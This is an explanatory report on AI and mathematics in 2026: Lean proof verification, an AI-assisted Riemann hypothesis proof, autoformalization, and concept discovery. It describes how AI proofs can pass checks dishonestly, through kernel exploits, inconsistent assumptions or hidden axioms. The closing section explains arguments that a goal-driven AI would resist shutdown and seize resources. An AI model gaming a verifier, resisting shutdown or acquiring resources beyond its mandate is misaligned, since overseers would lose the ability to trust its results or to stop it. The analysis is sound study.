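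Lean would report an error in the false proof that 2 = 1 at the step that cancels a − b, however natural that step looked. Mathlib's theorem for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor is not 0. Whoever writes the proof would have to show that a − b ≠ 0, which contradicts the assumption that a = b.

Lean checks a proof in two stages. A large program called the elaborator expands what a person or an AI has written, including any shortcuts, into full detail in a very simple language. A small program called the kernel then checks that detail against fixed rules, confirming at each step that every input is of the kind required. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts add up without knowing the business. If the elaborator or the AI makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the resulting proof. Only the kernel has to be right, so it helps that it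 is small.

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found one in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could make it accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a kernel bug from that summer, which briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers.

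Two main precautions guard against this. One is to export the finished proof as plain data and check it separately, so that none of the author's code can run during the check. The other is to use several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times explains.

### What a checker cannot settle

The Lean manual separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means. The kernel answers only the first. A formal statement can differ from the English one it is supposed to express, as in this example from a list of open problems on the website of the American Institute of Mathematics:

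```
theorem riemann_zero_simple {z : ℂ} (hz : riemannZeta z = 0) :
    deriv riemannZeta z ≠ 0
```

Read aloud, the formal version is "If z is a complex number where the zeta function is 0, then the function's derivative at z is not 0." A zero with this property is called simple. The English problem is about the nontrivial zeros, but the formal version also covers the trivial ones. The difference is harmless here because mathematicians already know that the trivial zeros are simple. A note beside the code explains this.

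Other differences can make a theorem worthless. Consider this one:

```
theorem too_easy (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : RiemannHypothesis
```

The theorem assumes a natural number less than 0. There is no such number, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a one-line proof. The theorem is true but proves nothing about the zeta function. In a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) gives inconsistent variables placed before a theorem as a simple way for an AI's proof to look believable when it isn't. The contradiction would be much harder to notice if it came from several definitions in different files.

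Conventions can also mislead. In Mathlib, dividing a number by 0 gives 0, because every function needs a value everywhere. This doesn't make Lean inconsistent, since the theorem about cancelling still requires a non-zero factor. But a formal statement with a fraction may include cases that a mathematician would exclude without thinking.

An unproved assumption is easier to catch. Lean lets anyone declare an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. This can be reasonable, for example when a published theorem would take too long to formalize, but Rute thinks every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and also shows whether the proof has any gaps marked `sorry`.

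No command can tell whether a statement is the one people meant, so somebody has to read it. According to its documentation on a Lean site, a tool called comparator guarantees that a submitted theorem proves the same statement as the one in a trusted file, if a few conditions hold, such as the kernel being correct. Experts can therefore check a short statement once and use it to test every claimed proof.

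### Checking the Riemann proof

Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Eight days before Alpöge released his claimed proof, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask of any proof "checked in Lean": whether the statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint certificate from the Lean and Mathlib communities dated 21 November, answers them in turn. The Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative both endorsed it.

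The statement was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge did not write his own target. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that formalized these functions and stated the hypothesis. Spread over three lines, with slightly simplified notation, it is

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
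```

In words, this is "For every complex number s, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2." It excludes 1 because the true zeta function has no value there, while Mathlib has to assign one.

These lines are correct only if `riemannZeta` is defined correctly. Mathlib proves that this function equals the usual infinite sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is smooth everywhere except at 1. These two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1, where its value is arbitrary, so Mathlib's definition must be correct.

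For the second question, the code has to compile on other people's computers. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* recommends releasing a full project that fixes the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, so that anyone can repeat the process. Alpöge's proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, called modules. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same export of the raw proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every module without an error and published a detailed log of his checks. Xataka reports that an isolated build at MIT matched byte for byte.

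To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent tool both found that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. The separate file uses none of Alpöge's definitions, so a strange or badly named definition somewhere in the proof's 17 million lines can't change what the final theorem means. People only had to understand the statement and the part of Mathlib it depends on.

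Sutherland made the same comparison for the proof's five main theorems, which include the generalized hypothesis. unwire.hk reports that all five depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One treats equivalent statements as equal, another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets a proof treat different descriptions of the same thing as equal, such as 1/2 and 2/4. Ordinary mathematics uses all three freely. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also tested whether he could use the result to prove another statement equivalent to the hypothesis. This would be a good way to find a mistake in the definition.

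Buzzard's last question was about flaws in Lean itself. Sutherland's log, as HeadTopics and unwire.hk report it, includes these results:

| Checker | What it checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Every module in turn | Accepted |
| nanoda, written in Rust | The full exported proof | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | The full exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
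| lean4lean | Every module in turn | Accepted, after five modules needed a higher limit on computing steps |

Separately written kernels protect against programming errors, but they all follow the same logic and would share any flaw in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore also relied on con-leche and another checker, con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. Those proofs assume that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. The checks also ran on an exported file that cannot run code, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not interfere with them.

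A few of Sutherland's runs were unfinished on 22 November, including his recheck of the full export with the official kernel, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com. The joint statement had already listed the official kernel among the programs that accepted the export, so somebody else had presumably completed that check. Several independent programs are very unlikely to make the same mistake on this one proof. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that something is wrong is "approximately zero". Few published proofs of even a hundred pages have been checked so thoroughly.

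### Autoformalization in 2026

Until recently, hardly anyone could have put a proof of this size into Lean. Volunteers built formal proofs gradually from a blueprint, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of every formal statement in a proof and how they depend on one another. At first, AI did not obviously do better. In May 2026 Meta published a paper in which it claimed to formalize 26 mathematics textbooks, but Kakaes reports that the paper was full of errors.

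By September the results were much stronger. Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The work took 11 days and about 13 million lines of Lean. According to Mereja, the first attempt stalled because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and his colleagues then used a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a shared graph of the theorems and their dependencies so that many agents could work without overwriting one another. The project also adapted files from earlier work by people, led by Buzzard, to formalize the same theorem. Comparator confirmed that the final statement of the theorem matched Mathlib's.

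On 9 November Anthropic's researchers said the job that had taken 11 days would now take 30 hours, about a ninth of the time. That month the startup Axiom Math announced four formalizations, of part of a textbook on cluster algebras, the Weil conjectures, the classification of finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of finite symmetry), and the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the Stacks Project's 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines a page. Axiom's team gave its agents only a loose hierarchy, and the agents found many of their own tasks.

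A reference work is harder to vouch for than a single theorem. Readers had to understand almost nothing inside the Riemann proof, because its final statement used only Mathlib's definitions. The Stacks Project is valuable for its own definitions and thousands of separate statements, and people will build on all of them. If one of these definitions is subtly wrong, Lean will still accept every theorem about it. Independent experts told Kakaes they were satisfied with Axiom's work, and Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, called it impressive. These endorsements are reassuring, but nobody could have read 16 million lines in the time available.

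While formalizing the classification, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, about two per paper, all of them minor and correctable. By Axiom's own count, then, human referees missed many small mistakes but still reached the right conclusion about a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages. A formal check also confirmed Helfgott's proof of his theorem on 10 November, thirteen years after he announced it.

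### What is an unreadable proof worth?

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought counting theorems was a poor way to measure progress in mathematics. He compared it to printing out the first 10,000 primes. He wrote in a 1994 essay that "what we are producing is human understanding". In his view, a proof that nobody understands has not yet served its main purpose.

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the product of mathematical work is understanding, which includes good judgement, well-chosen concepts and a sense of where to look next. He calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the residue of that work, which can be counted and, increasingly, mass-produced. He still values theorems because people use them to pass understanding to one another, though each reader has to rebuild it. In his account, AI has made establishing correctness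 the easier half of the job. Reading a proof, repairing it, teaching it and connecting it to other work takes years, and AI companies leave this half to academics without paying for it.

Terence Tao made a related argument in an October lecture at Caltech, saying that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone is now actively harmful" to mathematics in the long term.

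One reply is that people can use a result without understanding its proof. Many papers assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions are now theorems whether or not their authors can follow Alpöge's code. Moradifam points out that mathematicians already accept and apply the classification of finite simple groups and the four-colour theorem (any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ), although no one is expected to hold either proof whole in their mind.

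A correct formal proof can also be a starting point for understanding. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a theorem he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he had small doubts about it. Commelin led the team that checked it. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified the proof with only minor corrections and also simplified it, without fully understanding it. Lean makes this possible because it rechecks every change. A mathematician can delete an assumption and see from the later steps that fail where the proof depends on it.

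Scholze's theorem is an encouraging precedent, but it had two human authors who knew what they were trying to do and could answer questions. Mint quotes Alpöge's admission that he released "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Erdős problem 728 is a closer precedent. Early in 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro and the Lean agent Aristotle produced a formal proof, and Moradifam reports that the mathematician Sothanaphan translated it into a conventional argument. So people can recover readable mathematics from a machine's code, at least for a much smaller problem.

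Thurston and Collas could accept all these examples, because each becomes valuable in their sense once somebody explains it. They disagree with the optimists about whether enough people will do that. There is good reason to worry that too few will if companies release hundreds of results at once and the rewards go to whoever is first. That worry supports funding explanation, but it is a weak argument against having the proofs. Even an unexplained proof leaves mathematicians better off than an open problem, since they know whether the statement is true and have a complete argument to study.

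### Shortening and explaining the Riemann proof

Mathematicians began on this within days. Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages was reportedly a joke, so the number of lines is a safer guide to the proof's length. Datta writes that the original contains a lot of unnecessary material, and that the team behind the compressed version also found the proof correct. The compressed version has some 76,000 lines, about 1/230 the length of the original, but would still fill more than a thousand printed pages.

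A shorter proof isn't always clearer. Removing repeated lemmas can shorten a proof, and it makes the structure easier to see. But an author can also shorten Lean code by replacing twenty explicit steps with one command that searches for a proof automatically, and a reader learns less from the command than from the steps.

The main effort so far to explain the proof in ordinary language is a draft by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. He published it to help colleagues follow the methods, according to unwire.hk. Alpöge has said he wants to understand the whole proof and put it into a form people can read. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that a complete human explanation was still missing.

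### Can AI systems explain their proofs?

Explaining a proof takes different abilities from finding one. A formal proof gives every step the same prominence, whether it is the central idea or routine arithmetic. A good explanation highlights the few steps that matter most, makes them seem natural, and shows what would go wrong without them. For Euclid's theorem, most of the explanation would be about why one should multiply the primes and add 1, with only a brief mention that the result has a prime factor.

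The most impressive example of an AI explaining new mathematics is probably Claude's account of how it showed that two thirds of the zeros are on the critical line. It makes both the argument and the failed attempts fairly easy to follow, but the central argument was short and used well-known tools.

Longer or less familiar proofs have been harder to follow. Readers needed Engel's clearer account of the paper on the six-dimensional sphere, and Alpöge himself doubted the machine-written summary behind his Riemann note. When OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August, it supplied Lean proofs and manuscripts that people had helped to prepare. Collas complains that the manuscripts name no co-author a puzzled reader could write to.

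One likely reason for the difference is that explanation is harder to train. Lean can check within minutes whether a proof is correct, so developers can reward a system for correct proofs, but no program can measure whether a reader has understood one. The best test would be whether readers can use the idea to prove something new, which might take months.

AI explanations are already useful for established mathematics. Moradifam describes AI as an unusually patient tutor that can offer another example, a simpler starting point or a hint. He also warns that its explanations sound confident even when they are wrong, and that students may mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding. A student can check an explanation of a textbook theorem against a book or ask a teacher, but when only a machine has worked through a new proof, there may be no one who knows it well enough to notice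 a mistake in the explanation.

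## Can AI systems choose good questions and invent useful concepts?

Most of the AI results of 2026 answered questions that people had already asked, some of them decades earlier. AI systems have a weaker record at coming up with good questions and useful concepts themselves. Small programs have rediscovered known concepts since the 1970s, and in August 2026 Claude, unable to answer one question, turned to a good one that it could answer. No system has yet built a theory that mathematicians agree is both new and important, although the Riemann proof may turn out to contain one.

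A machine can produce endless dull truths, for instance by joining known ones with "and". It therefore needs to rank true statements and definitions by estimating their interestingness, the quality that makes them worth a mathematician's attention.

Good concepts also affect which proofs a machine can find. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate that a blind search for a proof of D steps, with b choices at each step, has to examine roughly b^D sequences. With 10 choices and 20 steps, that is 10²⁰. A definition or lemma that cuts the proof to 10 steps reduces the search to 10¹⁰. They also report that the longest proof in Mathlib in October 2025 took about 600 lines, but would grow to a length of about 10¹⁰⁴ if fully unfolded into Lean's basic terms. People can read and write such proofs only because earlier mathematicians chose good definitions and lemmas.

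### AM's hand-written rules

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, short for "Automated Mathematician", at Stanford in the 1970s. It started with about a hundred basic concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb. Some rules created new concepts and others scored them. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and worked on whichever had the highest score.

One of AM's rules favoured extreme cases, so once it had the concept of a divisor, it looked at numbers with very few divisors. The numbers with exactly two are the primes, and those with exactly three (4, 9, 25, 49 and so on) are the squares of the primes. Under AM's rules, an unexpected link like this made both concepts more interesting.

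Lenat reported that AM started from sets and rediscovered counting, addition, multiplication, primes and the fact that every whole number above 1 factors uniquely into primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM could not prove anything, so it tested statements on examples, and Lenat decided which of its outputs were discoveries.

In 1984 Ritchie and Hanna published a critique of these claims, arguing that Lenat's written account did not match the program. He had described a simple, uniform procedure driven by general rules, but some important steps seemed to depend on special-purpose code that he had not properly explained. Other researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the success came from the general rules.

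Lenat and John Seely Brown replied the same year by explaining why AM had worked. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, and a small change to a short Lisp program often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics. This explanation defends AM's results but weakens the case for its scoring rules, because a program needs little guidance to find a good concept if most of the nearby possibilities are already sensible.

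### Graffiti's inequalities

In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz built Graffiti, a program that proposed conjectures about graphs. A graph invariant is a number that depends only on which points are joined. Graffiti looked for inequalities between invariants that held for every graph in its database.

One of its early conjectures was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never more than the independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. For four points in a row, each joined to the next, the six distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average about 1.67, and the independence number is 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

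Thousands of inequalities hold for every stored graph, so Graffiti needed a filter. Its best known filter keeps a new inequality only if it gives a stronger limit than all the existing ones for at least one stored graph. Suppose the list already says that the independence number is at least the average distance. The claim that the independence number is at least the average distance minus 1 is also true but weaker, so the filter removes it. Another candidate is that the independence number is at least the radius, which is the number of steps needed to reach every point from the best-placed one. For six points in a ring, the radius is 3 and the average distance is 1.8, so the filter keeps this candidate, which is also a theorem.

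Graffiti therefore scored how much an inequality added to those it already had. It used its database to make the first selection, and graph theorists then decided which of the remaining conjectures were worth proving. Barkeshli and colleagues note that Graffiti's conjectures led to many published papers. The papers are better evidence of interesting output than AM's rediscoveries are, because nobody knew the answers in advance. However, Graffiti could not invent new concepts. It could generate good questions, but only about invariants that people had supplied and selected.

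### A toy example of compression

AM and Graffiti both used rules designed for their own subjects. A more general proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin, who suggest viewing importance as compression. An important theorem, on this account, is one that shortens the proofs of other theorems. Definitions can be scored in the same way. Barkeshli and colleagues discuss a formula from research on computer programs, which in words is

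value = length of the old library − length of the definition − length of the rewritten library

Imagine a library of proofs from before anyone had defined a prime. Wherever a proof needs the idea, it has to say "whole number greater than 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself", which is 12 words. Suppose this happens 20 times, for a total of 240 words. The definition "A prime is a whole number greater than 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself" costs 16 words, and the 20 passages then need only one word each. The rest of the library doesn't change, so

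value = 240 − 16 − 20 = 204 words

If the phrase had occurred only once, the value would be 12 − 16 − 1 = −5, and with two occurrences it would be 24 − 16 − 2 = 6. Whether a definition is worth keeping therefore depends on the library. This fits the way mathematicians work, since they usually name an idea when it keeps coming up. The weakness is that a machine that kept only immediately useful concepts might discard the concept of a prime soon after finding it, because most of the proofs that use primes would not exist yet.

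Barkeshli and colleagues propose a related score for theorems, called efficiency, which is the total length of the simplest proof divided by the length of the statement. A high score means that citing a short statement saves a lot of work for anyone who needs the theorem, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone will need it. Fermat's Last Theorem scores very high, but so does a statement of the millionth decimal digit of π, which is also short and takes a long calculation to prove.

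### Fermat learns a scoring rule

Researchers can have a program search for a rule for judging interestingness instead of writing one themselves. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called Fermat that does this for elementary mathematics. Fermat stores its definitions, conjectures and theorems in a network that links each item to the ones used to make it. It has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and it passes the conjectures to an automatic prover.

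Fermat's rules can build familiar concepts in a few steps. It can start from multiplication, the relation y = x × z. One rule puts "there exists a z" in front, which gives "x divides y". Another counts the values of x for which this is true, which gives the number of divisors of y. Requiring that number to be 2 then gives the primes. But at every step the rules could have produced many other definitions, almost all of them useless.

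Fermat decides what to develop next using a short Python program that takes a concept and the current network and returns a score. To find a good scoring program, Tsoukalas and colleagues extended FunSearch's loop of writing, testing and improving programs, and tested each one by letting it guide an exploration. A language model also periodically picks out useful pieces of code from the best programs and saves them for later ones. The resulting programs were notably better than hand-written ones at guiding Fermat to concepts in number theory and finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements).

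An exploration earns one point for each item it produces from a preset list of well-known mathematics, and nothing for anything else. The score therefore reflects what past mathematicians valued. This is a sensible way to train a measure for guiding exploration, because a measure that leads to primes may also lead to good concepts that nobody has thought of. But a new concept earns nothing whether it is brilliant or useless, so a high score cannot show that Fermat would recognise a brilliant one.

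Other systems avoid such a list by rewarding difficulty. Minimo, which Barkeshli and colleagues also describe, treats a conjecture as interesting if its prover can barely prove it. The problems therefore get steadily harder, much as they did in AlphaProof's training. But difficulty is a poor guide to importance, since the millionth digit of π takes a lot of calculation to find and is still unimportant. Rewarding an agent for reaching somewhere new, a simple form of curiosity, helps it explore a maze but doesn't help much in mathematics, where nearly every new statement is uninteresting.

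### Euler's formula and homology

In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that every polyhedron satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, so the conjecture is false. Mathematicians kept the formula and found that it needed a term for holes. The tools they developed to count holes became homology, a central part of modern geometry.

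Homology gives each surface three whole numbers, b₀, b₁ and b₂. The first counts the separate pieces. For the surfaces of a cube or a picture frame, b₁ is twice the number of holes and b₂ is 1. The corrected formula is

V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂

which gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 for the cube and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for the frame.

In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could find both sides of this equation and connect them. Their system has two agents. The conjecturing agent fits formulas to data about surfaces, the simplest being spheres and tori (the surface of a ring doughnut). It earns a large reward if an automatic prover can prove one of its statements and that statement passes some checks for triviality. It also earns a small reward for longer statements. The sceptical agent tries to stop the conjecturing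 agent from succeeding by controlling which surfaces it can see. It can introduce counterexamples, like the picture frame for Euler's formula.

The full system found a provable statement that connects the two sides. Aggarwal and colleagues then removed one part of it at a time to see which parts mattered. The table gives the share of statements that contained each concept in their simplest test.

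| Version | Contained V − E + F | Contained b₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting alone | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents, no reward for provability | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| No sceptical agent | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% |

Learning made a clear difference, since formula fitting alone produced 750 statements without either concept. The reward for provability barely changed how often V − E + F appeared, but it raised the share with b₁ by about three quarters. This resembles the history, in which Euler noticed a pattern in examples and homology came out of attempts to explain and prove it. The sceptical agent's effect on b₁ is less certain because the error ranges of the last two rows overlap.

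The system scored provability and length, not interestingness. Aggarwal and colleagues judged the output by looking for concepts they already knew to be important. They also gave the system a considerable head start by describing each surface with matrices and supplying standard quantities calculated from them. b₁ can be calculated from those quantities with a single subtraction. They acknowledge that realising one could describe surfaces with this kind of algebra was itself a breakthrough. The experiment is therefore good evidence that attempts at proof can help a program pick out a useful concept, but much weaker evidence that a program could have invented homology.

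### Asking a language model for the next great conjecture

Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, looked for conjectures that might reorganise a whole field, as the Riemann hypothesis did. They had OpenAI's GPT Pro write 20 candidates and then score each out of 10 for how fundamental, new and potentially significant it was. The top candidate, which scored 8.5 on all three, was that one mechanism explains several kinds of sudden change in large random logic problems.

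The last stage translated each candidate into Lean. All 20 were valid Lean statements, and two automatic tools failed to prove any of them. Wong and colleagues treat this as a sign that the candidates are new and non-trivial, but a better explanation is that labels replace the mathematics in the Lean versions they print. The top candidate became, roughly, the statement that any object with the properties "C013.invariant.0" to "C013.invariant.3", and a few others like them, also has the property "C013.relation". Such a statement contains nothing an automatic tool could use to prove it, whether the idea behind it is profound or meaningless.

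The weakest candidates confirm that these checks did no useful filtering. Two entries, titled "Multi Direction Candidate Screening Draft" and "Three Direction Conjecture List", passed every Lean check, although they scored 2 on every scale and do not sound like single conjectures. The candidates were therefore selected only by GPT Pro's judgment of its own work. The project shows that a language model can write ambitious conjectures in the right style, but it gives almost no evidence that any of them is a good question.

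### What mathematicians single out

One can test a measure of interestingness against mathematicians' choices. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, did this for Mathlib. He recorded which theorems contributors list as the main results of a file, which appear on lists of important theorems, and which have their own names. He then described each theorem by features such as the length of its statement and proof, how many layers of earlier results it rests on, and how many subjects its proof draws on, and fitted a simple statistical model to weight the features.

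To test a score, he compared pairs of theorems from the same subject, one of which people had singled out. He checked how often the score ranked that theorem higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Score | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in other proofs | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Proof length divided by statement length | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| Language model that reads the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
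| All features known once someone has proved the theorem | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Those features and the language model together | 81% | 87% | 84% |

No single feature predicted as well as the combination. The ratio of proof to statement, which is close to the efficiency score above, is informative but misses a lot. Later use did worst, and adding it to the other features did not improve the predictions. This is a problem for a simple version of the compression account, since a lemma that thousands of proofs rely on may save more writing than a famous theorem without becoming famous.

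Taste was also fairly consistent. A single set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted separately to each kind of choice. Under these shared weights, theorems scored higher if their proofs were deep, drew on many subjects and were long compared with the statement. Giving algebra or probability its own weights didn't improve the predictions. Individual authors had stable preferences of their own, but these were small compared with the preferences they shared.

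These results suggest that a machine could learn much of what mathematicians mean by "interesting" from examples of their choices. They are less helpful for deciding what to try next, partly because many of the features describe the proof, which a conjecture doesn't have. Also, somebody had already judged every theorem in Mathlib worth including, so the model learned to tell the best theorems from good ones but was not trained on the countless dull truths outside the library. Gangloff also studied only theorems, and a new definition may be harder to judge.

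### Ten criteria for autonomous discovery

Barkeshli and colleagues list ten things a fully autonomous discoverer should do. The right-hand column compares each one with what AI systems had done by late November 2026.

| The system should | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Use a language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts | Lean and ordinary prose both can |
| Produce proofs that others can verify | Many systems do |
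| Tell whether a theorem is new, meaning hard to prove from what it knows | Partial; systems still present known results as new |
| Propose theorems and prove them | Claude did so in its August work on the zeta function, with encouragement |
| Propose definitions | Fermat does in elementary mathematics; research-level cases are unclear |
| Select a few proposals as discoveries | Fermat and Graffiti do in narrow areas |
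| Give reasons for its selection | Partial, mostly through numerical scores |
| Produce a research programme as well as a proof | Partial; agents plan long searches, usually towards a goal that a person set |
| Have independent evidence that it chose well | Strong for famous problems, weak for new concepts |
| Keep making discoveries as it adds earlier ones to its knowledge | No convincing demonstration |

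They also had three language models grade five earlier systems against the list. Fermat did best overall. The grades are only a rough guide because the models often disagreed. For instance, they gave three different answers on whether AlphaEvolve could keep expanding its knowledge in a closed loop.

In May 2026 OpenAI's model refuted the unit distance conjecture, and Gangloff notes that mathematicians have since checked and understood the counterexample. An AI counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed in July. Only weeks before the first result, Barkeshli and colleagues had written that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, outside narrow problems where it searched a predetermined space. They also wrote that a sceptic could still regard every joint discovery as the work of people using a tool. That view is harder to defend for these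 two results, because a person posed each problem but a model found the answer.

In April, Barkeshli and colleagues knew of no system that had passed what they call the "acid test", which is to keep making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it runs. That judgment also still holds. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are impressive in number, but they came from a large set of problems. To pass the test, a system would have to use its own results to decide what to study next, and later rounds would have to be as interesting as the first.

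The August zeta run comes closest to such a step, because Claude turned one of its failed attempts into a new question. The question was a good one, and Claude came to it while working on a problem that a person had chosen.

### Has AI built a new theory?

Barkeshli and colleagues name two final tests of a mathematician, human or machine. The first is to solve an important open problem. The second is to discover a concept that helps solve such a problem, or one that opens new directions and that people go on to use. AI systems passed the first test in 2026, and the debate is now about the second.

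Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) makes the sceptical case. It sorts the AI results up to August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The unit distance result, for example, applied algebraic number theory to a problem in geometry. An algebraic number theorist who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but such experts had no particular reason to look. The essay accepts that making this kind of connection is creative, but argues that no AI had developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. It expects this to change sooner rather than later.

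The results of September and October did not clearly refute that claim. Even OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis seems to have relied largely on known ideas. On 3 November, Gangloff wrote that the year's AI contributions had pursued fixed objectives within a relatively fixed set of concepts.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released 17 days later, is a much harder case. If Tao's expectation in March was right, the proof must contain either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this was partly why mathematicians prize the problem, Understanding AI reports.

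On present evidence, a new connection is the more likely of the two. Mathematicians had wanted for decades to carry proofs from function fields over to whole numbers, so that analogy was not new. The step that looks new is the use of chains of theta lifts in Stepanov's method. IBTimes UK reports that Alpöge's timeline also includes determinants and divisibility calculations. These are established tools, though a proof can combine established tools into what amounts to a new method.

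Nobody outside the project can yet say whether the proof has the new ideas that mathematicians hope for, as Maynard cautioned. Understanding AI reports that it is too long, broad and rough for anyone to know. At the end of November Datta expected the translation from code into ordinary mathematics to take a while. The compressed version should help. Readers could apply the compression test to it and look for the definitions that shorten it most, since any new theory is likely to be in them.

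If AI systems do find a theory, they will probably find it jointly with people. According to Off the Kuff, Steven Strogatz thought Alpöge had clearly played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore. Hindustan Times reports that many mathematicians see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover together what neither could alone. Such a discovery would show that AI can contribute to new theory, but not that it can decide by itself which theory is worth building.

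The sceptical claim therefore still stands for AI working alone, and is unsettled for AI working with a mathematician. The method of the Riemann proof already covers more than the original hypothesis, which is a good sign. Mathematicians usually call something a theory once other people have used it on problems its inventors did not have in mind. Other people can't start using the chain of theta lifts in this way until somebody explains how it works.

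## Why would an AI set on a theorem seek resources or protect itself?

An AI system trying to prove a theorem may have a better chance with more computers and more time, and it has no chance if somebody switches it off halfway. If it chooses actions by how much they help, it has a reason to acquire computers and prevent the shutdown, even though nobody gave it either goal. Whether it would do so depends on the drawbacks of the action, what else the system values, and what it is able to do.

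### Minsky, Omohundro and Bostrom

A long-standing example comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers, which could search through proofs more efficiently. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes the story from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI. The machine would destroy people without any hostility toward them, because the planet is useful material and its goal gives it no reason to leave the planet alone.

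The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) generalized the argument in "The Basic AI Drives". He claimed that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless it was designed very carefully. It would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The argument applies whether the system is a neural network or a theorem prover. A robot that values playing chess will play no more games once it is off, so it rates that outcome very low and acts to prevent it. More space, time, energy and matter are also useful to it, because they make almost any goal easier to reach.

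The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) separated two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents would tend to share certain instrumental goals. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists five: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

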